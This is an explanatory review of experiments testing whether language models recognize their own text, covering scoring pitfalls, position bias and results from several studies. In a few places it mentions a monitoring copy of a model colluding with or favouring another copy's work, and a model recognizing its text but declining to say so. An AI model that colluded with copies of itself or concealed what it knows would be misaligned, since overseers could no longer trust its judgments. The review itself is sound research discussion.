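# Whether Language Models Recognize Their Own Text

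## What it means for a language model to recognize its own text

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and self-recognition is its ability to tell text it generated from text by another source. Experimenters measure this ability by asking the model and recording its answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define self-recognition in nearly these terms and use the word "self" only in an empirical sense, without claiming that the models have any notion of themselves. A program could therefore pass a recognition test without having a self. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether current models pass. The possible meaning of a pass depends on how these models produce text and what they retain afterwards.

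### How a model writes and what it retains

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next position. The probability that a prompt c leads to a whole answer of n tokens is the product of the steps:

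P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Experimenters control the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives practically the same answer each time. At one, it draws tokens according to the probabilities the model computed. Panickssery and colleagues collected their texts at temperature zero, *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7, and *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) used 1.0. At the higher settings, the text is one of many answers the model could have given. Another model could often have given it too, so the wording can make one model a more likely author than another but seldom proves which one wrote the text.

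The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of existing text. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that a model never encounters the consequences of its own outputs during this stage, so pretraining doesn't reward recognizing them. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, typically by training it to produce only the assistant's side of conversations.

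A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, so a conversation doesn't change them. Within a conversation, the model works from the context, which is all the text exchanged so far. A new conversation starts with a new context. Some products save notes from old conversations and add them to later ones, but the model still receives these notes as text in the context.

An evaluator given a text it wrote last week cannot recall writing it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, a collection of tests of awareness in language models, call the task "amnesic authorship attribution". The evaluator can use the text itself and whatever it retains from training. St. Amand and colleagues note that this may include machine-written prose and discussion of AI systems from the pretraining data. It may also include experience of the model's own style of answering. Ackerman and Panickssery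 (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, argue that the small Meta model they studied probably acquired such experience in post-training.

This kind of information can be missing or out of date, because pretraining ends before the finished model has written anything. Bai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a list of candidate authors that included its own name, and some of its reasoning treated "gpt-5" as a model that did not exist.

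### The terms of the experiments

The generator is the model that wrote a text, and the evaluator is the model that judges it. One model can fill both roles under different prompts, and in a test of self-recognition, the evaluator wrote some of the texts it judges.

In the pairwise format, the evaluator reads two texts and picks the one it thinks it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues tell the evaluator that one of two responses was "originally produced by you in another conversation" and ask for its number. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many models tend to favor the text in a particular position, so experimenters show each pair twice, with the order swapped.

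In the individual format, the evaluator reads one text and judges whether it wrote that text. This is harder because the evaluator has no other text for comparison. The format also allows attribution bias, a tendency to claim or deny authorship of nearly every text.

Much of the interest in these tests comes from the use of LLM judges, which are language models that score or rank models' answers, sometimes including their own. Several groups have measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than the output's quality warrants. Panickssery and colleagues stress that a model can prefer its own texts without recognizing them as its own.

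Researchers can also teach a model the task by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, here texts labeled with who wrote them. With examples from 500 news articles, Panickssery and colleagues brought OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 to over 90% accuracy. Because the experimenters supplied the labels, this result shows that the texts differ in some way a program can learn, but an external classifier, a separate program trained to identify which source wrote a text, could learn the same difference without recognizing any text as its own.

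### Whose text counts as "own"

The word "self" covers at least four different things in this literature, and a model can succeed under one meaning while failing under another.

The narrowest case is a model recognizing its own text within the same conversation. Chat software labels every message with a role (system, user or assistant), and the model's own messages carry the assistant label. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text under each label in turn and asked the model who had written it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 under the assistant label and at most 0.07 under the others. Seven of the 25 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) recognized their own messages in this sense. The text under the assistant label need not have come from the model, so the experiment measures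 how a model treats the label rather than whether it recognizes a style. Models may also recognize their text within a conversation in another way: *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that they check text already in the conversation against their earlier internal activity, that is, what they had been about to write. Neither method works once someone copies the text into a new conversation without its label.

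In most recognition experiments, a model's own text is text that the same model, with identical weights, wrote in another conversation. A provider runs many copies of a model at once, so under this definition a text counts as the evaluator's own even if a different copy produced it. St. Amand and colleagues tabulated five earlier studies, and all five used this definition.

In a wider sense, a model recognizes its own text if it can tell that the text came from its model family or developer. Models usually know which family they belong to. Bai and colleagues asked ten models "Who are you?" ten times each, and nine of them named their own family every time. The exception, GLM-4.5 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, called itself Claude in half of its answers. Recent models can also connect a text to a developer. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut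 and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A model that knows its own developer and recognizes that developer's style could label every text in that style as its own, including texts written by other models from the same developer. Three of the ten generators in the study by Bai and colleagues were OpenAI models, so knowing their family could not have been enough for those three to identify their own texts.

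In the broadest sense, a model's "own" text is text written by any AI. Desai and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. A model this accurate would do very well on a self-recognition test if people had written all the texts that weren't its own, even if it had no information about which AI it is. The choice of those other texts therefore determines which meaning of "own" a test measures, however the question is worded.

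### How the same answers produce different scores

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 texts one at a time, of which it wrote 10. It answers "no" to all of them. Ninety answers are correct, so its accuracy is 90%, although it has found none of its own texts. The remedy is to compute the share of correct answers separately for own and foreign texts and then give each share half the weight:

½ × (0/10) + ½ × (90/90) = 50%

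Random guessing would get the same score. The table compares the always-"no" evaluator with one that always answers "yes" and one that has some ability to recognize its own text.

| Evaluator | Own texts claimed (of 10) | Foreign texts rejected (of 90) | Plain accuracy | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Always "yes" | 10 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Partly able | 6 | 72 | 78% | 70% |

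The partly able evaluator has lower plain accuracy than the one that ignores the texts. The proportions come from Bai and colleagues, who used 100 texts from each of ten models. Because one text in ten was the evaluator's own, they set 90% accuracy as the baseline to beat. Four of their models (GPT-5 and the DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok models) behaved much like the evaluator in the first row and almost never claimed a text as their own. St. Amand and colleagues use the equal weighting, which gives a model with complete attribution bias a score of 0.5.

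Another method uses the model's probabilities instead of its stated answers. Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the probability that the model gave to the word "Yes", and counted a success whenever it was higher after the model's own text than after the foreign one. Suppose 90% of the texts are foreign, and an evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 4% after each of its own texts and 1% after each foreign text. If it always gives its likelier answer, it says "no" every time. It then scores 90% on plain accuracy and 50% when the two kinds of text are weighted equally, but 100% on this comparison. The evaluator has information that distinguishes the texts, but its stated answers don't reveal it. Two studies can therefore report very different scores for the same behaviour, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers computed it.

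### Four explanations of a good score

Proper scoring removes the effect of blanket answers, but it leaves open how an evaluator reached the right ones. There are four main candidates:

- *Surface cues*: the evaluator goes by a feature such as length or formatting that happens to separate the two sets of texts.
- *Judged quality*: the evaluator claims whichever text seems better, which passes for recognition as long as its own answers are the better ones.
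- *Familiar wording*: a model's own text tends to have low perplexity for it, meaning that the wording is predictable to that model, and the evaluator may claim whatever it finds predictable.
- *A self-model*: the evaluator holds information about itself as a particular system, including how it tends to write, and compares the text with that information.

Only the self-model amounts to self-knowledge, but the categories in the list are not sharply separated. Ackerman and Panickssery distinguish "true" self-recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from mere discriminability, the detection of any consistent difference between two sets of texts. Relying on length could be either. One evaluator may pick the longer text because it learned in training that it writes at length, while another may notice that the texts differ in length and guess that the longer one is its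 own. Panickssery and colleagues similarly point out that if a model recognizes its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works, and an experimenter who treats it as a mere confounder has misread the result. A correct answer alone does not show whether the evaluator knew its own style or guessed from a difference, so the informative experiments are the ones in which researchers change one cue and check whether the answers change with it.

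The distinction matters for the claim that self-recognition is part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe this as the skill of identifying which of the model's general knowledge applies to itself and its situation, and using it when choosing actions. They hold that researchers can test this skill in behaviour and should distinguish it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. Self-recognition fits the description because the evaluator has to apply a fact about itself to the text before it. In AwarenessBench, Li and colleagues classify the ability as self-awareness and reserve "situational awareness" for knowledge of the environment, although they took the task from a set of tests called the Situational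 Awareness Dataset. This disagreement is mostly about labels, and it matters more which explanation is correct, because an evaluator that merely picks the better text has given no evidence of knowing what it is. The ability matters in practice wherever one copy of a model checks another's work, since a checker that recognizes the work as its own could judge it with bias or collude with the copy that wrote it.

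## Tests that pair a model's text with someone else's

The early experiments on self-recognition, from 2023 and 2024, mostly used the pairwise format. Their results differ on which models can recognize their own text, but are more consistent in showing that models score highest when a person wrote the other text.

### Fables

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023) reported on a project from an August 2023 hackathon in *Turing Mirror*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 the morals of 189 short fables by human authors, and each model wrote a new fable of up to ten sentences for every moral. The same three models then judged pairs of fables. Some pairs contained the judging model's own fable and a person's, and others contained its own fable and another model's. A third set paired a person's fable with another model's, so the judging model only had to tell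 human from machine.

Every pair appeared in both orders, and all three models turned out to favour one position over the other. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the excess:

adjusted accuracy = accuracy − (share of answers naming that position − 0.5)

Suppose a model picks the first fable in 70% of the trials where that is the correct answer, but in 80% of all trials. Its adjusted accuracy for the first position is 0.70 − (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.40, which is below chance. The researchers averaged this figure over both positions.

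After the correction, GPT-3.5 picked its own fable over a person's 98% of the time and over another model's 81% of the time. Claude 2 picked its own over a person's 63% of the time and was near chance on everything else. GPT-4, generally the strongest of the three, was near chance against people and picked its own over another model's 35% of the time.

An evaluator that noticed no difference between the texts would be right about half the time, so a score that far below 50% means GPT-4 was responding to some difference and attributing it to the wrong author. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggested, as a very speculative idea, that GPT-4 recognized its fables but was unwilling to say so. They also noticed that GPT-4 did badly only where the prompt contained the word "AI", so the wording of the question may be the simpler explanation.

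### News summaries

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed places in the experiment that made the question well known. Panickssery and colleagues released it in April 2024, and it later appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that include human-written summaries. XSUM has BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and CNN/DailyMail has articles with three or four short "highlights".

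The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 summarize the same articles. They prompted the models for one sentence of no more than 30 words for XSUM articles, and three or four lines of fewer than 20 words each for CNN/DailyMail articles. To remove the most obvious giveaways, they then deleted opening phrases such as "Here are some highlights", stripped bullet points and matched the punctuation and capital letters to the human summaries.

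In the test prompt, a user said they had some summaries "written by you and some written by others" and could no longer tell them apart. The evaluator saw the article and two summaries and had to answer with only "1" or "2". The prompt did not identify the other summary's author.

The score is an average of probabilities, not a count of right answers. Panickssery and colleagues took the probabilities that the evaluator gave to "1" and "2", rescaled them to add up to one, and recorded the probability for the evaluator's own summary. They then repeated the question with the summaries swapped and averaged the two values to cancel position bias. An evaluator that gives "1" a probability of 0.9 regardless of the texts gets 0.9 when its own summary comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for a score of 0.5. An evaluator that gives "1" a probability of 0.9 when its own summary comes first and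 0.7 when it comes second gets 0.9 and 0.3, for a score of 0.6, even though it answered "1" both times.

The paper also reports how often each evaluator kept to the same summary after the swap:

| Evaluator | Articles | Score | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.672 | 54% | 15% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.747 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
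| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.535 | 27% | 15% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.481 | 15% | 23% | 62% |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | 0.514 | 9% | 8% | 83% |
| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.505 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only GPT-4 showed a clear ability to recognize its own summaries. When it chose the same summary in both orders, it was right 78% of the time on XSUM and 96% on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 chose by position in every CNN/DailyMail pair, so its answers there don't show whether it can recognize its own summaries.

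The paper's summary presents these results more favorably. It reports 73.5% accuracy for GPT-4, whose two scores average 0.71, and accuracy above 50% for all three models. But GPT-3.5 scored below 50% on CNN/DailyMail, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each averaged about 0.51. Panickssery and colleagues published no error bars or significance tests, so there is no good reason to treat 0.51 as different from chance.

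Accuracy depended heavily on who or what wrote the other summary. All three evaluators did best against human summaries, and Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its own summaries only from those. It failed completely against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4. The researchers had expected GPT-4 to reject Llama 2's summaries more easily than GPT-3.5's, since Llama 2 is less similar to GPT-4, but it did no better against Llama 2.

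GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on fables but lost to it on summaries, and the reason is unclear. Besides the kind of text, the experiments differed in their prompts and in the temperature used to generate the text, which was 0.75 for the fables and zero for the summaries. Only the summary experiment scored the evaluators by their probabilities. Panickssery and colleagues mention the conflict and conclude that the field needs tests on more varied material.

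### The same summaries, one at a time

Panickssery and colleagues also ran the individual format, with "Yes" and "No" as the only answers. To compare the results with those from the pairs, they divided the evaluator's confidence in "Yes" for its own summary by the sum of that confidence and its confidence in "Yes" for another author's summary of the same article. Chance is again 0.5. For this part they added summaries by Claude 2 to the comparison.

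| Evaluator | Articles | Against Llama 2 | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 | Against Claude 2 | Against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | XSUM | 0.638 | 0.526 | – | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.619 | 0.602 | – | 0.634 | 0.715 |
| GPT-3.5 | XSUM | 0.514 | – | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.581 |
| GPT-3.5 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.502 | – | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 | XSUM | – | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.502 |
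| Llama 2 | CNN/DailyMail | – | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.495 |

In five of the six rows, the highest score is against text written by people. GPT-4 is the only evaluator that scored well above 0.5 against other models, and its lowest score, 0.526, was against GPT-3.5, a model from the same developer.

These converted scores don't show how strongly the models were biased toward claiming or denying authorship. Before the conversion, GPT-4's average confidence that it had written a summary was below 0.2 for every author, including itself, so a user reading its answers would have seen it deny writing nearly all of the summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias, with averages above 0.7 for every author.

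### Continuations of human text

*Me, Myself, and AI*, published by Laine and colleagues in July 2024, presents the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes a recognition task that uses continuations instead of summaries. As Ackerman and Panickssery describe it, the model reads the opening of a human-written text and writes a plausible continuation, then later has to pick out its version when shown it beside the original. The openings come from the EU AI Act, Reddit and other sources. Several larger models beat chance, but the small Llama 2 chat model did not, although it had distinguished its own news summaries from human ones.

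Ackerman and Panickssery consider this task harder than the one with summaries. A likely reason is that a model continuing someone else's text imitates that writer and so shows fewer of its own habits. However, the EU AI Act is public, and an evaluator that was trained on the true continuation could recognize it and choose the other text by elimination. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues chose little-known fables partly to reduce this risk.

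St. Amand and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the original task compared models only with people. Ackerman and Panickssery reused part of the dataset with longer excerpts and added continuations by other models. Their Llama 3 model picked its own continuation over the human one more often than chance, but it could not pick its own over those of other models. With only the human comparison, this result would have looked like a success. On summaries the model managed both, until the researchers controlled for length.

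### Why human writing is the easier comparison

Ackerman and Panickssery trace the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of post-training in which people's ratings shape how a model answers. Developers train their chat models in similar ways, and the models' writing is more alike than it is like human prose. St. Amand and colleagues add that current models share much of their training data and architecture.

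The human texts in these experiments also have distinctive styles. One of the CNN summaries, written like a headline with the small words left out, reads "Man says pickup truck was folded in half; he just has cut on face". A chat model given an ordinary request for highlights is unlikely to write this way, so an evaluator can rule out the line as its own without knowing how its summaries differ from those of GPT-4 or Claude.

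Other language models besides Gemini 4 Carbon can also detect machine text in general. *Mirror Minds* (Baradia, Gupta and Kundu, 2025) reports 90% accuracy on four public datasets with a detector that combines several language models and needs no training examples. In the blog post *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs describes an informal test by the writer Adam Kucharski, who gave Claude ten stories by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ten of his own. Claude rated each of the GPT-5.5 stories more than 80% likely to be machine-written and none of Kucharski's above 22%. Kucharski then asked GPT-5.5 to improve his ten stories, and Claude judged five of the new versions to be machine-written. The sample was small, but Claude had written none of the original stories, so it must have relied on something other than self-recognition.

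A short calculation shows how far such a detector could get in a recognition test. Imagine an evaluator that spots machine text perfectly but has no information about itself. Against a human text it is always right, and between two machine texts it can only guess. If a share h of the pairs contains a human text, it scores

h × 1 + (1 − h) × ½

A model that can tell machine text from human text, but can only guess between its own text and another model's, would score 100% when all the comparison texts are human, as in the original continuation task. In the pairwise experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, one of the three comparison authors was human, so if the three count equally, the model would score ⅓ + ⅔ × ½, or about 0.67. GPT-4's overall score on XSUM was 0.672, which could be explained by detection of machine text alone. Its 0.747 on CNN/DailyMail is too high for this explanation,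 and so are its individual-format scores of 0.60 to 0.63 against other models' CNN/DailyMail summaries. GPT-4 must have been sensitive to some difference between its own summaries and those of other models, though its summaries may also have been better.

A general ability to detect machine text does not explain every case in which a model tells its own text from a person's, either. In the fable experiment, GPT-3.5 told its own fables from human ones almost perfectly, but it scored only about 35% when it had to tell other models' fables from human ones. A good general detector would have done well on both. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the newer models imitated human writing better, which would have made GPT-3.5's fables stand out. In that case, GPT-3.5 responded to something particular to its own fables. It may have recognized its own style, or it may have picked the text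 that looked least human. The prompts for the two comparisons also differed, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

Failure against other models is ambiguous as well. A model could know its own style accurately and still fail to tell its text from that of a model with nearly the same style. For this reason, Ackerman and Panickssery expect true self-recognition to produce success against people and failure against other models. But a model that could only detect machine-written text would show the same pattern, so this pattern is not enough to tell the two abilities apart. Success against a closely similar model would be better evidence of self-recognition, because it would take more than general knowledge of how chat models write.

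### What a pairwise score can show

A score reliably above chance shows that the two sets of texts differ, that the evaluator detects the difference, and that it links the difference to the right author when asked which text it wrote. GPT-4 failed at the last step on the fables, as did GPT-3.5 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it chose the wrong text in both orders more often than the right one.

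Such a score doesn't show whether the evaluator recognized its own text or rejected the other one. The prompt states that one of the two summaries is the evaluator's work, so the evaluator can answer correctly by ruling out the human one. Panickssery and colleagues distinguish self-recognition from the detection of machine text because it concerns a model's introspective ability rather than a third party's ability to tell sources apart. The test format doesn't separate these abilities, because an external classifier could also pass.

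When the comparison text comes from another model, evaluators may also choose the text they judge better instead of recognizing their own. Llama 2 failed against both OpenAI models, and GPT-3.5 struggled against GPT-4. This would happen if each evaluator claimed the better summary, but also if GPT-4 were simply the most capable at recognition. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

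A score near chance doesn't prove that a model can't recognize its own text. The two texts may be nearly identical in style, or a strong preference for the text in one position may hide any ability to tell them apart, as may have happened with Llama 2.

Success on pairs also does not predict what a model will do when nobody tells it that one of the texts is its own. GPT-4 usually identified its own summary in a pair, but when it saw the same summaries one at a time, it denied writing almost all of them. The pairwise score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond when it comes across text by another copy of itself during a task, where it has no second text to compare and no assurance that it wrote anything it is reading.

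## Tests with a single text or a list of possible authors

Two studies that found little or no self-recognition used only text written by language models, so an evaluator could not raise its score by telling machine-written text from human writing. One study asked the evaluator to pick out its own answer from up to five. The other showed it a single text and asked either whether it had written the text or which of ten models had.

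### Security questions

To confirm a customer's identity, a company may ask for something only that customer is likely to know, such as the name of a kindergarten teacher. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted this idea to language models. One of their worries was that two sides in a legal dispute might hire copies of the same model, and that a copy which noticed this could predict the other side's moves. Their test needs only a model's written answers, so outsiders can run it on commercial models whose weights and probabilities are secret. It has three steps:

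1. Each model wrote 500 questions. The prompt asked for a question whose answer would help the model determine whether another instance of itself or a different model had replied.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, sampled 300 questions from each model and put them to all ten models without explaining their purpose. Even the model that had written a question answered it in a new conversation. The researchers then discarded answers that named a model or its developer, which left 50 to 200 usable questions from each model.
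3. Each model read a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and picked the answer it had most likely written.

The ten models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Cohere's Command R+. Each made more than 45,000 choices. The researchers repeated the experiment with answers limited to 100 and to 250 words, because smaller models can perform poorly on long prompts.

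Many of the questions asked for an arbitrary choice, such as naming any entity and describing three of its attributes. These have no correct answer, so a model that could predict its own choices could use them to find its reply. Other questions tested a skill, such as counting how often the letter "e" occurs in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The ten replies to that question ranged from three, which is correct, to eight. An evaluator might confuse authorship with correctness here, because if it counts again and gets three, it has a reason to reject "eight" even if it gave that answer itself.

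The models did no better on questions they had written than on questions by other models. A model that could predict its own habits should have been able to write questions that brought them out. Some models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, but no more than three of the ten models exceeded 80% on any one question.

### Results with two, three and five answers

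Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two answers, 33% with three and 20% with five. To compare the three settings, Davidson and colleagues assumed that an evaluator gives each answer a score and picks the highest. The scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one, around an average of zero for other models' answers and X for the evaluator's own. With two answers, the chance of a correct choice is

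P(correct) = Φ(X / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An evaluator with X = 1 would be right 76% of the time with two answers, 63% with three and 49% with five, although its ability is the same in all three cases. The researchers worked backwards from the observed accuracy to X, and then calculated the accuracy that this X would give with two answers.

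After this conversion, many models had similar scores in all three settings. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better with three or five answers than with two, while GPT-4 and Mixtral did worse. About half the models scored above 50% in every setting, but some of the others scored well below it. In the two-answer test, both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 usually picked Claude's answer over GPT-3.5's. Claude chose its own answer about 88% of the time, and GPT-3.5 chose its own only about 30% of the time.

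The order of the answers also affected the models' choices. Claude 3 Opus tended to pick the last answer and Llama 3 8B the first. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias with two answers but tended to pick the last with three or five. In the models the researchers examined most closely, these biases grew with the combined length of the answers. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and used 30 random arrangements per question for the larger sets.

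Averaging over the orders makes the test fair but can understate an evaluator's ability. Suppose the preferred position adds β to an answer's score. An evaluator with X = 1 and β = 2 picks its own answer with probability Φ(3/√2), or 98%, when that answer is in the preferred position, and Φ(−1/√2), or 24%, when it isn't. The average is 61%, compared with 76% for an unbiased evaluator of equal ability. The biased evaluator would be right 93% of the time when it picked the less preferred position, but only 56% of the time when it picked the preferred one. Davidson and colleagues found that models were generally more accurate when they chose against their usual position. But position bias can only pull a score towards 50%, so it can't explain why GPT-3.5 chose its own answer over Claude's only 30% of the time.

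### Picking the best answer

Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they judged best, regardless of who wrote it. The models broadly agreed on whose answers to choose, and their order of preference resembled public rankings of model ability, with GPT-4 as the clear exception. When the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred instead, the overall pattern changed little.

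In another test, the two answers were to different questions, and the evaluator saw neither question. Many scores moved towards 50%, most noticeably for Llama 3 8B. This fits the explanation, because quality is hard to compare across unrelated answers. Some habits of style would remain, but an evaluator may also find style harder to compare when the subjects differ.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may lead a model to treat any answer that would earn a high rating as one it could have written. Developers who use large groups of raters would teach their models similar preferences, which would explain why the evaluators agreed. Davidson and colleagues call their conclusion a conjecture because they had no objective measure of quality. St. Amand and colleagues later tested the same idea using ratings based on people's votes.

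Some models also opened their answers in recognizable ways. Llama 3 70B often complimented the user or expressed excitement about the question, and Claude 3 Opus often said it could not help because it was an AI system and then answered anyway. The researchers had GPT-4 label such openings and refusals. The table shows how often each model identified its own answer under the 100-word limit.

| Evaluator | Neither | With an opening phrase | With a refusal |
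|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Command R+ | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The openings helped the two highest scorers a great deal, but without the openings both still picked their own answers more often than chance. They may have recognized something else about their answers or judged them better. Quality doesn't explain GPT-4's result well, because a strong model that always picked the answer it judged best should have picked its own more than 52% of the time.

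GPT-4 had done better with news summaries, where it could distinguish its own from those of other models. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because the summaries were short and structured, the group of models was smaller, and the model versions may have differed. They found no general or consistent self-recognition in any of the ten models they tested, all available in 2024.

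### "Did you generate this text?"

Bai and colleagues tested models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, and the Chinese models Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. The 20 prompts covered general subjects such as renewable energy, remote work and the role of art in society. Prompts like these tend to produce conventional essays, which may have made the models harder to tell apart.

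Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length, one at a time, and answered yes or no to the question "Did you generate this text?"

| Length of texts | Mean accuracy | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 82.1% | 47.9% | 90.0% |
| 500 words | 72.3% | 11.4% | 90.0% |

No model beat the 90% accuracy that always saying "no" would achieve. Mean accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on the longer texts, although they contain more evidence of style and should have made the task easier. Much of the fall came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model that said "yes" to most of the longer texts. The lowest score, 11.4%, must be Gemini's, because a model can only score that low by saying "yes" to at least 786 of the 900 texts that other models wrote. GLM-4.5 also said "yes" too often, to nearly half of all texts.

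Two further measures separate the models that denied too much from those that claimed too much. Precision is the share of claimed texts that the evaluator really wrote, and recall is the share of its own texts that it claimed. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An evaluator that claimed every text as its own would have a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 18%. All ten models had F1 scores below 30%. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok had recall near zero, and their high precision was based on very few claims. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini and GLM had higher F1 scores than those four, but only because they claimed so many texts, most of which other models had written.

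Bai and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt first listed the ten possible authors. GPT-4.1's F1 score improved but remained low, and the overall results barely changed.

### Credit for famous names

In a second task, the evaluator had to choose the author from the list of ten. Accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both text lengths, about what random guessing would give. The evaluators attributed 94.0% of the shorter texts and 97.7% of the longer ones to GPT or Claude models, although these models had written only 40% of the texts.

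This bias limited how accurate the evaluators could be, but it does not fully explain their low scores. Even with the bias, they would have scored about 42% on the longer texts if they had correctly identified every GPT and Claude text and been right each time they named another model. They scored lower, so they must also have misidentified most of the GPT and Claude texts.

Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did so for the longer texts. GPT-4.1 always identified itself, but this is weak evidence of recognition because evaluators named GPT-4.1 unusually often regardless of who wrote the text.

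Bai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM. These models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as the leading systems and associated good writing with them. Some took "mini" or "flash" in a name as a sign of weaker writing, or expected Chinese models to write English differently. So the evaluators in this task may also have relied on quality but, given a list of names, attributed good writing to the models they considered best instead of to themselves.

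An evaluator can notice a real feature of style and still name the wrong author. In one text, GPT-5 noticed the pattern "not merely X but Y" and attributed it to Claude, but Gemini had written the text, and "not merely" was most common in Gemini's writing. GLM's mistakes may have a similar source. It sometimes called itself Claude and associated Claude with good writing, which would explain why it claimed so many texts when asked only whether it had written them.

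Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, found a more extreme case with computer code. They showed OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex 257 pairs of short programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which program Claude had written. It was right 7.8% of the time. In nearly all the pairs, only Gemini's program contained a docstring, a short description of what the code does, and GPT-5.3-Codex usually attributed that program to Claude. Docstrings would have been a good clue for identifying Claude Haiku 4.5, which included them in 98% of its programs, but Claude Opus 4.6 included them in only seven of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex may have relied on outdated information about how Claude models write code, or it may have attributed the more polished program to the model it rated as stronger. Barkhordar and Thapa could not tell which, but a score so far below the 50% expected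 from random guessing shows that GPT-5.3-Codex could distinguish the two styles.

### Inability or reluctance

A model that denies writing its own text may be unable to recognize it, or training may have made it reluctant to claim authorship. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea", which supports the second explanation. Bai and colleagues accept that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition so that the models do not appear conscious.

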